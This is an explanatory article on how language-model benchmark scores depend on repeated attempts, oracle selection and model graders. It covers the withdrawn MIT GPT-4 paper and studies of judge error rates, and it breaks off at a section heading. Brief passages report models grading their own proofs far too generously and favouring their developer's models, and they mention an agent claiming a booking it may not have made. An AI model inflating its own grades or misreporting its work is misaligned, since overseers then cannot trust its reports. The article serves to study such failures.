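# Self-grading and repeated attempts in measuring what language models can do

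## What does a benchmark score say about a language model?

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most benchmarks cover one field, such as school mathematics or Python programming, and come with an answer key, a set of reference answers or tests that the makers fix before any model responds. An evaluator puts each question to the model, grades the responses and publishes the share that pass. Developers quote these shares when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose between products. Regulators use them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

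Many evaluators depart from this routine in one of two ways. Where no answer key exists, or checking against it is awkward, they have a language model grade the responses, sometimes the same model that wrote them. They may also let the model being tested try a question several times and count the question as solved if any attempt passes. Either change can alter a score substantially without any change in the model being tested.

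### One run is one draw

A language model writes its response one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. One early pick can change the rest of the response, so the model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Each question $i$ therefore has a success probability $p_i$, the chance that one sampled response to it is correct. This probability depends on the model, its prompt, its settings and any tools it uses. A clearer prompt can raise $p_i$ with no change to the model.

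Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on question $i$ as

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the average score that the model would get on that question over endless repeats, and $\epsilon_i$ is noise that averages out to zero. When every response scores either 1 or 0, $x_i$ is just $p_i$. Suppose $p_i = 0.6$. A single run records a 1 with probability 0.6 (noise of +0.4) or a 0 with probability 0.4 (noise of −0.6). It never records 0.6, which is the number the evaluator wanted.

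Pass@1 is the average of $p_i$ over all the questions, and a run with one attempt per question estimates it. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, describes the score from such a run as "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity" and warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

The noise in the estimate depends on how the success probabilities vary across the questions. Suppose that on a benchmark of 100 questions, Model A always gets the same 60 right and the other 40 wrong, while Model B has a success probability of 0.6 on every question. Both have a pass@1 of 60%. But Model A scores 60 on every run, while Model B's score has a standard deviation of about 5, so a 55 on one run and a 65 on the next would not be unusual. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for agents,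 meaning models that act through tools, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, because average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They propose running each task several times, estimating its success rate $\hat{p}$, and averaging $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over the tasks. Using the true success rates, this consistency measure is 1 for Model A and 0.04 for Model B.

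Evaluators can reduce the randomness in a model's answers by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the likeliest one, but some variation remains, partly because providers process requests in batches, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Miller's deeper objection is that lowering the temperature changes what is being measured. On a true-or-false question with a one-token answer, a model that is right 60% of the time at the ordinary temperature is always right at zero, and one that is right 40% of the time is always wrong. If the success probabilities on such a test are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, pass@1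 is 2/3 at the ordinary temperature and 3/4 at zero. Miller advises evaluators to leave the temperature alone. For one-token answers they can read the probability of the right token straight from the model, and for longer responses they can ask several times and average the scores.

### Four choices behind a score

Anyone who reports a benchmark score has chosen, knowingly or not, which questions to ask, how many attempts to allow at each, how to pick the attempt that counts, and who or what grades the answers.

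How far a benchmark score generalizes depends on the choice of questions. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, so the score is evidence about a skill as well as about performance on those questions. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST released *New Report*, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider population of similar ones. An evaluator estimating generalized accuracy must report a wider margin of error, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score.

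When a model attempts each question several times, the evaluator needs a rule for combining the attempts. The evaluator can average the grades, submit the most frequent answer, pass the question if any attempt passes, or require every attempt to pass. The evaluator can also let the model retry until an attempt passes and ignore the failures. Using the answer key to choose an attempt or decide when to stop is called oracle selection. A user with a real question normally has no answer key. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to document their rule for combining attempts because it affects what they are measuring.

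### Kinds of grader

One arithmetic question is enough to see the graders at work. How many pencils are there in 17 boxes of 24? The answer key holds 408. Suppose that a model, asked five times, responds as follows:

1. 398
2. 408
3. There are 408 pencils in the boxes.
4. 398
5. 408

The slip behind 398 is an ordinary one: 17 × 4 is 68, and the model took it for 58.

Exact match, the simplest grader, compares the response with the key character by character. It therefore accepts the second and fifth responses but rejects the third, even though it is correct. Anthropic, which develops Claude, notes in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that graders written in ordinary code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Many evaluators make exact match less strict by first extracting the final number from the response.

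Programming benchmarks rely on unit tests, short programs that run the model's code and check its output. An evaluator could ask for a function that converts a number of boxes into a number of pencils, and test that it returns 408 for 17. Because the test checks only the output, a function that returns 408 for every input would also pass until someone added a second case. For agents, a similar check can inspect the result of the work instead of the model's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the check should be whether the reservation exists in the database.

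A model judge is a language model that grades responses. With the answer key, it only has to decide here whether "There are 408 pencils in the boxes" means the same as "408". Without the key, it has to work out the answer itself or go by how convincing the response looks. If it makes the same mistake in the calculation, it will accept 398 and mark 408 wrong. In self-grading, the judge is the model that wrote the response, so an error in its arithmetic can affect both the answer and the grade.

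Human graders can handle essays, research reports and other work that has no single right answer. Anthropic treats expert judgement as the gold standard for calibrating model judges, though it is slow and expensive. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise asks evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that once evaluators decide to automate grading, they may drift towards questions that a machine can easily score and away from the ability they originally wanted to measure.

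A grader can reject correct responses or accept incorrect ones, so describing its errors takes two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. A perfect grader has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero. On the pencil question, exact match accepts two of the three correct responses and neither of the incorrect ones, so its TPR is 67% and its FPR is zero. The judge that repeats the slip has a TPR of zero and an FPR of 100%. Both graders accept two of the five responses and so give a score of 40%, although 60% of the responses are correct.

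A grader's errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If 60 of 100 responses are correct, a grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 25% accepts 54 of the correct responses and 10 of the incorrect ones, giving a score of 64%. That is close to the true 60%, but 16 of the grader's verdicts are wrong. Finding these errors requires a trusted verdict on each response, from an expert or a sound answer key. An evaluator who uses a model judge because no key exists still needs such verdicts for at least a sample of responses to estimate the judge's error rates.

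The scores in the table are all for the same model on the same pencil question, with the five responses in the same order, and only the attempts, the rule and the grader vary.

| Attempts | Rule | Grader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The only attempt counts | Exact match | 0% |
| Five | Average of the grades | Exact match | 40% |
| Five | Average of the grades | Model judge with the key | 60% |
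| Five | Average of the grades | Model judge without the key, making the same slip | 40% |
| Five | Most frequent answer | Model judge with the key | 100% |
| Five | Any pass is enough | Exact match | 100% |
| Five | All must pass | Model judge with the key | 0% |
| Until one passes | The accepted attempt counts | Model judge without the key, making the same slip | 100% |

In the last row, the model stops after one attempt. The judge has accepted the wrong answer, 398, so the question is counted as solved.

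### Sometimes, usually, always

People use a score to support at least three different claims: that the model can do a task at least sometimes, that it usually does, or that it always does. The statistic for the first claim is pass@k, also known as coverage, which is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, averaged over the questions. The statistic for the second is pass@1. The statistic for the third is pass^k, the chance that all $k$ responses are correct, also averaged over the questions.

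Models A and B both score 60% on pass@1, but they differ on pass@5 and pass^5. Model A scores 60% on both, because repeating a question never changes its result. Model B has only about a 1% chance of failing a given question five times in a row, so its pass@5 is 99%. Its chance of succeeding five times in a row is about 8%, which is its pass^5. Model B would look nearly perfect from its pass@5 alone and nearly useless from its pass^5 alone. A pass@1 of 60% also doesn't show that a model usually gets each question right, since Model B does but Model A always fails the same 40 questions.

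Which claim matters depends on the use. A programmer who can test five drafts and keep the one that works needs only one success. An airline customer wants a correct booking the first time, and the airline wants that for every customer. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% chance of success on each try, which has a $0.75^3$, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. Anthropic says that teams first use a hard task to ask "Can we do this at all?" Once the agent passes it routinely, they keep the task to ask "Can we still do this reliably?"

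No finite number of attempts can prove that a model always succeeds. A model with a 0.9 probability of success on each attempt will pass five out of five about 59% of the time, and an evaluator who saw only those five passes could not tell it from a model that never fails.

### Valid for one claim, invalid for another

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a claim based on a score. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, where three American associations have jointly published standards since 1966, according to *Testing Standards*, a page from NCME, one of the three. On this view, people can ask whether a particular score from a particular procedure supports a particular claim, but not whether a benchmark is valid in general.

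Salaudeen and colleagues separate the steps between a number and a claim. A measurement assigns a value: the system answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad correctly, or 75%. An evaluation interprets that value in context, for instance as proficiency in competition algebra. A claim then goes further. They compare two claims that someone might rest on Olympiad results, that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, and that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The first concerns what they call a criterion, something an evaluator can measure directly by opening the textbook and asking. The second concerns a construct, an abstract ability that nobody can observe except through stand-ins, and it needs far more evidence. (Whether a test captures the construct it is meant for is the question of construct validity.)

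Their first inference is somewhat weaker than they suggest. They justify it by saying that Olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra, but the competition keeps mostly to school mathematics. Olympiad performance is probably linked to performance on textbook problems through general mathematical skill, which is itself a construct. Their ordering of the two claims still holds, and I agree with their lesson that a score may support a modest claim even when it is too weak to support an ambitious one.

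The same test applies to attempts and graders. Counting the pencil question as passed if any of the five tries succeeds gives a score of 100%, which is good evidence that the model can reach 408 within five tries but poor evidence that a user who asks once will get it. The 40% from exact match understates how often the model is right, but it may be a fair measure of how often the model gives a bare number in the expected form, which could matter to someone feeding the answers into a spreadsheet. The 40% from the judge that makes the same mistake is evidence only of how often the judge agrees with the model. Asking the model another thousand times would reduce the noise in that figure but not the error caused by the judge's mistake.

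## How did GPT-4 get a perfect score on an MIT curriculum?

In June 2023, a paper that combined self-grading with repeated attempts drew wide attention. In *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had solved every question on a test drawn from MIT's degree courses in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). Iddo Drori of Boston University posted the paper on 15 June. Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, found it the next morning and soon published a detailed critique. Drori withdrew the paper on 24 June.

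The team collected 4,550 questions and their solutions from the problem sets, midterms and final exams of 30 courses. They randomly selected 288 of these as test questions, leaving out any that relied on an image. GPT-4 got the perfect score on those 288, although some coverage, such as AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers*, reported it for the whole collection. Without the extra prompting, GPT-4 solved 88% of 3,825 question parts, some of which had images.

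Drori had made a similar claim before GPT-4 was released. In slides for a February 2023 talk, Drori (2023) wrote that ChatGPT solved "only" a third of the curriculum but that his team's methods solved all of it. He argued that the methods were fair because asking a model a question without examples is like asking a person who has never studied the subject, so a model should get worked examples and several attempts, as human learners do. The argument has some merit, since students do learn from examples and check their work. But unlike a student in an exam, GPT-4 did not have to decide alone when an answer was finished.

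### The prompt cascade

GPT-4 first answered each question zero-shot, meaning with no worked examples in the prompt. A separate call to GPT-4 then graded the response from 0 to 5, using the question and the reference solution. A question counted as solved if its response got full marks. GPT-4 tried the remaining questions again with the next kind of prompt, and the score at each stage included every question solved so far. The question counts below are the published rates multiplied by 288, and may be off by one or two because of rounding.

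| Stage | What GPT-4 received | Solve rate so far | Questions solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The question alone | 90% | 259 |
| Few-shot | Similar questions with their solutions | 93% | 268 |
| Chain of thought | An added instruction to reason step by step | 95% | 274 |
| Self-critique | Its own last answer, to review and improve | 97% | 279 |
| Experts | An instruction to answer as a particular expert | 100% | 288 |

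Zhang and colleagues took the rising figures as evidence that the four added techniques improve performance. But the figures are a running total, which can't fall and would probably have risen even if the team had just repeated the zero-shot prompt, because GPT-4's responses vary between attempts. Their table of results doesn't include that comparison.

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), a later study of GPT-4 on university courses, reported each prompting strategy separately. On the 98 open-answer questions of one computer science course, the zero-shot prompt scored 65.0%, the expert prompt 67.4% and the best of the eight strategies 74.6%. Counting a question as solved if any strategy got it right raised the score to 89.6%, 15 points above the best single strategy. EPFL, the Swiss university behind the study, said in its announcement, *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*,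 that systems like GPT-4 can answer up to 85% of assessment questions. That figure is closer to the pooled score on this course than to the score of any single prompt.

The MIT team's code allowed more retries than the five rows of the table suggest. 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!* (2023), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, reproduces the code from the students' critique. For each question, the program collected three experts, and for each expert it tried up to three prompts and two rounds of critique, stopping when the grader accepted a response. This allowed up to 15 graded attempts per question, so the final score resembles a pass@15 more than a pass@1. GPT-4 usually had no record of its earlier failures, because the program started a new conversation for each prompt. In the critique rounds, however, it was given its previous answer, and one of the two critique prompts called that answer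 incorrect.

### What a perfect grader would have fixed

The students objected mainly to the grader, the stopping rule, the worked examples and the questions. A perfect grader would have fully resolved only the first objection.

GPT-4 graded its own responses, but it could see the answer key, so this was a milder form of self-grading than in the pencil example. A judge with the key can still miss an error, and the students worried that GPT-4 would bring the same misunderstandings of technical subjects to its grading. The solve rates by type of answer, which also rest on GPT-4's grades, weakly suggest leniency. Multiple-choice parts had the lowest rate, at 81%, and open-ended parts reached 91%, even though guessing should help most on multiple choice. Leniency could explain this, because a generous grader has more room with an open-ended answer than with a chosen option that either matches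 the key or doesn't. But the multiple-choice parts may also have been harder.

Even a perfect grader would not have fixed the stopping rule. The program decided whether to try again based on GPT-4's grade, which drew on the reference solution. This is oracle selection. The students compared it to someone with the answer sheet telling a student whether each answer is right, until one is. They pointed especially to multiple-choice questions, which made up 16% of the test. If each had four options, a program that guessed at random 15 times would hit the right one about 99% of the time, and a perfect grader would accept it.

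Other experiments have isolated this effect. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revised their answers to reasoning questions under two conditions. When the correct label determined when to stop, scores improved. When the models decided for themselves whether to keep an answer, accuracy fell on every benchmark. Part of the benefit of a right-or-wrong signal is that it protects answers that are already right. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (July 2026) compared unaided self-reflection with revision after a signal that revealed only whether the first answer was correct. It found gains of 1.1 to 7.4 points across all five models, and much of the gain came from models no longer changing right answers to wrong ones. The MIT cascade gave the same protection, because one accepted response was enough and a later failure could not undo it.

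Telling a model that its answer is wrong seems to help most when there are few possible answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested small open models that were told only whether an answer was wrong, not where the error was. With the better of two retry methods, an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model went from 21% to 67% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Its starting score was below the 25% expected from random guessing. On problems from AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, the same model went from 9% to 25%. Some of the improvement may be real correction, but ruling out one of four options helps a second guess much more than ruling out one of a thousand numbers.

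The few-shot examples would have been a problem even with a perfect grader. The team's software searched the collection for questions similar to the one being tested and put them in the prompt with their solutions. This is a normal technique as long as the examples are different enough from the test question. But the students found that some examples matched the test question almost word for word. They also found 14 duplicates among the 288 test questions, some identical and some differing by a few characters. They said GPT-4 was "like a student who was fed the answers to a test". To gauge the extent of the overlap, they wrote a script that measured the longest run of text each question shared with its examples. This measure is imperfect because two parts of one problem can share a long introduction but ask for different things. When an example was the same question, though, GPT-4 could copy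 the solution and get full marks.

GPT-4 could not have worked out the answers to some of the questions. According to 新智元, the students identified at least 10 such questions and put their share of the test at about 4%. One called itself a variation on "problem 2" but did not include problem 2. Another required access to an interactive terminal, which GPT-4 did not have, and one was a statement with no question in it. If 10 of the 288 questions are unanswerable, a correctly graded model working from the question alone should get no more than 278 right, or 96.5%, except by luck. The reported 100% was therefore suspicious in itself. According to Wccftech (2023), the students reasoned that either solutions had leaked into the prompts or the grading was wrong.

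### Regrading the zero-shot answers

GPT-4 scored 90% with a single zero-shot response to each question, so the few-shot examples and retries can account for only the last ten points of the perfect score. The 90% figure depends on the grader and the questions. Zhang and colleagues reported the same zero-shot rate on 2,946 text-based question parts from the wider collection, again with GPT-4 as the grader.

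The students ran the zero-shot test again and had people grade the responses. AIM reported a result of 62.5%. In a later update covering 96 questions, about a third of the test, Chowdhuri and colleagues reported that about 58% of the responses were correct, 32% were incorrect, and the rest were either invalid or mostly correct. The students graded some of the responses themselves, and PhD-level volunteers who had contacted them graded the rest. The students warned that they had not yet double-checked the grades.

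The two rates also come from different samples. The students graded new responses, not the ones GPT-4 had graded, and covered only a third of the test questions. The published rates cover all 288 questions and the larger set of text parts. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. A 90% solve rate would mean about 29 wrong answers in all 288 questions, and the students counted about 31 in the first 96. Even if every "invalid or mostly correct" response deserved full marks, their rate would rise to about 68%.

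Without human grades for the responses that GPT-4 accepted, it is harder to say how much of the gap is due to its lenient grading. The code also contained an error. The function that built the zero-shot prompt expected an expert followed by a question, but the cascade supplied them in the opposite order. The prompt therefore told GPT-4 that it was the exam question and gave it the expert as the question to answer. The prompt still contained the exam question, and GPT-4 may often have answered it anyway, but the error would tend to lower the zero-shot rate, so it does not help explain a figure as high as 90%.

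If the students' rate is roughly right, a perfect grader would have sent around 90 to 120 questions into the later stages instead of 29. In those stages, GPT-4 would have received near-copies of some solutions and many more chances to answer. Its final score could still have been very high, as the pooled 89.6% in the EPFL study suggests, but its single-attempt score would have been closer to 60% or 70%.

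### Statement and withdrawal

On 24 June three of the paper's co-authors, the MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, released a public statement. They said that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors and after hearing of problems that needed correcting first, according to Wccftech, which quoted the statement. According to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), a summary of reporting by the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, Solar-Lezama also said that MIT instructors had not permitted the use of their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had. Drori withdrew the paper the same day. The withdrawal notice cites a lack of permission to release the data and the model trained on it, and does not mention the grading or the retries.

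The professors ended their statement with "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." The students had been more careful, objecting to the paper's methods but leaving open whether a language model could pass MIT's courses. They were right to leave it open, because a provisional score of 58% on a third of a flawed test could not settle the question.

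## How well can a model grade without an answer key?

When GPT-4 graded its own answers to MIT exam questions, it had the reference solutions in its prompt. Evaluators often have no solutions to supply, so the grading model has only the question and the response. The published score then depends on how many wrong responses the grading model accepts and how many right ones it rejects.

### From error rates to a score

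Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's responses are correct. The judge accepts a fraction TPR of them, which contributes $p \times \text{TPR}$ to the score. The remaining share, $1-p$, is incorrect, and the judge accepts a fraction FPR of that. The observed score $q$ is therefore

$$q = p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$$

With $p = 0.40$, a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.30, correct responses contribute 0.38 to the pass rate and incorrect ones contribute 0.18. The evaluator publishes a score of 56% for a model that is right 40% of the time, and nearly a third of the responses that passed are wrong.

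The same judge would understate the score of a very strong model. A model that is right 95% of the time would score about 92%, because the judge would have few wrong answers to accept by mistake and many correct ones to reject. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the model is right about 86% of the time. The judge also narrows the gaps between models. Each extra percentage point of correct responses adds only TPR − FPR, or 0.65 of a point, to the measured score, so a true lead of 20 points looks like a lead of 13.

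Some judges are too strict even with weaker models. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with those of human raters. The raters accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge 62.1%. The judge accepted only about 3% of the answers the raters rejected (its FPR), but it also rejected 15% of the answers they accepted (a TPR of 85%), partly because some were accurate but short on detail.

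Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured both rates on a larger scale. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of published devices is. A program computed the answer key from a database of 45,441 device records. One open model, Qwen3-14B, answered each question in six set-ups, ranging from relying on memory to querying the database. Of the 4,530 answers, 20.4% were correct. Three language-model judges then graded every answer, both with and without the key.

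| Judge | Answer key | TPR | FPR | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 97.7% | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 69.3% | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 83.4% | 10.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 58.9% | 45.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 92.7% | 17.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77.6% | 58.0% | 62.1% |

Because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about four to one, the FPR mattered far more than the TPR. Even with the key, Qwen3-14B overstated the score, although it rejected 16.6% of the correct answers and accepted only 10.3% of the incorrect ones. Qwen3-14B was grading its own answers, but that need not be the reason it was lenient without the key, since Qwen3-8B was even more lenient.

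Opus rejected nearly a third of the correct answers when it graded without the key. Its score, 23.0%, is close to the true score only because it also accepted roughly the same number of wrong answers.

The formula holds for any set of responses, but the two rates can differ between sets, which can make a ranking wrong. The set-up that relied on memory was right only 4.2% of the time, but Qwen3-14B, grading without the key, accepted 67.9% of that set-up's wrong answers and ranked it first of the six. Opus accepted between 6% and 11% of the wrong answers from the set-ups that searched the literature as text, but 46.6% from the set-up that queried the database. Opus's grades gave that set-up an accuracy of 66.4% instead of 52.6%. Methods for correcting a judge's scores have to account for these differences. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes one that lets the two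 rates vary across the evaluation set.

### Questions the judge cannot solve

On the pencil question, the judge without the key repeated the model's slip and accepted the wrong answer. Instead of relying on its own answer, a judge can read the response for mistakes, but that doesn't work well either on a question it can't solve. It may catch a contradiction or an arithmetic error, but it will miss a false assumption it would have made itself. Language models usually write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so style doesn't help much either.

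This problem is worse than the judge's average performance suggests, because wrong responses are concentrated on hard questions. Suppose that half the questions on a benchmark are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, the model's success probability is 0.8 and the judge's FPR is 10%. On hard questions, they are 0.2 and 60%. Four-fifths of the wrong responses are then to hard questions, so the FPR across the benchmark is 50%. Averaging the two rates would give 35%, and checking the judge only on easy questions would give 10%.

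In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's ability to answer a question affects how well it grades other models' answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions from 2023. Six models answered all 200. Three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or unsure, and the team dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. The human labels for each judge's own answers showed which questions it could solve.

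The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The solar cell study shows why the correction for chance matters. Opus without the key agreed with the truth on 84.9% of answers, but rejecting every answer would have achieved 79.6%. Opus's kappa was 0.557, while rejecting everything would score 0.

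The next table gives the kappas from *No Free Labels* for judges grading one response at a time, both without a reference answer and with a human-written one.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
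| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it had got wrong than on questions it had got right, although for Yi the difference is well within the margin of error. Kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong responses, which differs between the two groups, so comparing the same questions with and without a reference is safer. Giving GPT-4o the human reference raised its kappa by 0.13 on questions it could answer and by 0.65 on questions it couldn't.

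Letting the judge write its own reference did not solve the problem. On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa for grading single responses was 0.13 with its own reference and 0.16 with none. When it chose the correct response from a pair, using its own reference lowered kappa on those questions from 0.30 to 0.16. Across all the questions, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 when grading single responses with human references, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own references. The two models were level when choosing from pairs, as measured by F1, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives.

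A model can write the reference, as long as someone checks that it is right. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached a kappa of 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had verified. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had put errors into.

The study probably exaggerates the benefit of a human reference, because the annotators saw the same reference and had instructions to grade as if it were correct. A judge that follows the reference will agree with them even where the reference is wrong. This effect is probably small, since the professionals had checked the references carefully. It also can't explain why the benefit was so much larger on questions the judge had got wrong.

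### Taking the official answer away

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, removed the official answer from the grading instructions and left the questions and responses unchanged. The 24 open-ended questions came from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. Lin added a set of official answers, where they existed, and a blank set. Each of the six combinations of model and effort level then graded all eight sets three times, for a total of 3,456 grades.

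Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The judge term captures how lenient each judge is overall, and the residual covers the remaining disagreement about particular answers. The ICC would be 1 if the judges agreed on every answer's mark, and 0 if the mark depended only on who did the grading. It can fall because judges disagree more or because they give all the answers similar marks. For example, the ICC is 0.89 if the standard deviation is 0.20 for the answers' average marks and 0.07 for the disagreement. If the spread between answers halves to 0.10 and the disagreement stays the same, the ICC drops to 0.67.

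The removal test used 12 of the 24 questions and a further 1,152 grades. The ICC was 0.880 with the full marking scheme and almost the same, 0.888, when Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer. When Lin removed the official answer too, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer to remove, so the drop came from the other nine.

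Without the key, the judges still separated better and worse answers as clearly as they had with it on the mathematics question and one civics question, where they could work out the answer themselves. On questions that needed the key, the spread between the answers' marks fell to about a third of its earlier size. With the key, more reasoning effort moved a judge's average mark by at most 0.006 of full marks, but without it, judges using more effort stayed closer to the marks they had given with the full marking scheme.

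No person graded these answers, so the ICC shows only whether the six judges agreed, and they could agree perfectly and all be wrong. In Lin, the judges also graded the official answers, which gives a more direct sign of error. Those answers averaged 0.990 of full marks with the full marking scheme but 0.957 without the key. Without it, the judges were therefore marking down answers that were correct by definition, even as they became more generous overall.

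In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found the same leniency across three languages. Adding the reference answer to the prompt reversed as many as 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings, though the typical share may be lower. On the subset that people had also graded, the changes generally brought the judge closer to the human verdicts.

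Lin concludes that a cheap judge is good enough if it has the official answer. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) supports this for pass/fail grading of olympiad proofs. On 1,000 proofs graded by experts, cheap judges with a reference solution were as accurate as the strongest judges, while earlier work without references had found cheap judges about 10% behind. Some models must be too weak for this, though. Lin's cheapest judge was a recent commercial model. In the solar cell study, Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, accepted 17% of wrong answers even with the answer key in its prompt.

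Other information can partly replace a key. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured a judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and the share of wrong responses rejected, and is 0.5 for guessing. The judge scored 0.645 with no supporting material, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 with a reference answer, although part of the reference's advantage came from correct answers repeating it. Background material helped less in Han and colleagues' test. Giving Opus up to eight passages from the literature raised its kappa only from 0.557 to 0.576, because eight passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. Showing Opus the database queries and their results helped more. Its FPR on the database answers fell from 46.6% to 26.0%, because it could spot errors such as a query that computed a mean instead of a median.

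### Models grading their own proofs

Proofs are difficult to grade even with a key. Two valid proofs of the same theorem may have little in common, and an invalid one may match the reference solution closely until one bad step, so the judge has to follow the argument.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had 11 models attempt each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times. Two people with olympiad experience independently graded each solution out of seven. The team then had three of the models grade the same solutions, giving them a marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer. These models gave their own work far higher marks than the human graders did.

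| Model | Human graders | The model itself |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 |

All three judges had an answer key, so these figures are not evidence about judging without one, though people sometimes cite them that way. The results show that a key is not enough when the judge can't reliably tell a sound argument from an unsound one. Two of the judges were generous to other models as well as to themselves. o3-mini gave every model at least 10.5 points, and its highest mark, 23.8, went to QwQ, which the human graders gave 1.2. Claude 3.7 marked five other models above itself. o4-mini came closer to the human marks overall, but it gave its highest mark to itself and awarded 41.3% more points to responses from models made by OpenAI, its own developer. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tested judges on university-level proofs, found much less of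 this favouritism. Any preference for models of the same family was small compared with the general inflation of grades.

Stronger models have replaced these early 2025 ones, but researchers still check model grades of proofs by hand. For the 2026 olympiad, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. When the three marks were within a point, the team took the lowest, because in its experience model judges are "overly generous". It then reviewed every solution by hand and found that small wording problems in the marking schemes had often misled the judges.

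*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with human graders on 48 solutions to the 2025 problems. Two experts who graded the solutions had a weighted kappa of 0.76, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. No model agreed with the human grades that closely. The sample is small, and the researchers planted the errors, so the models might do better or worse on mistakes that arise naturally.

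### The case for judging without a key

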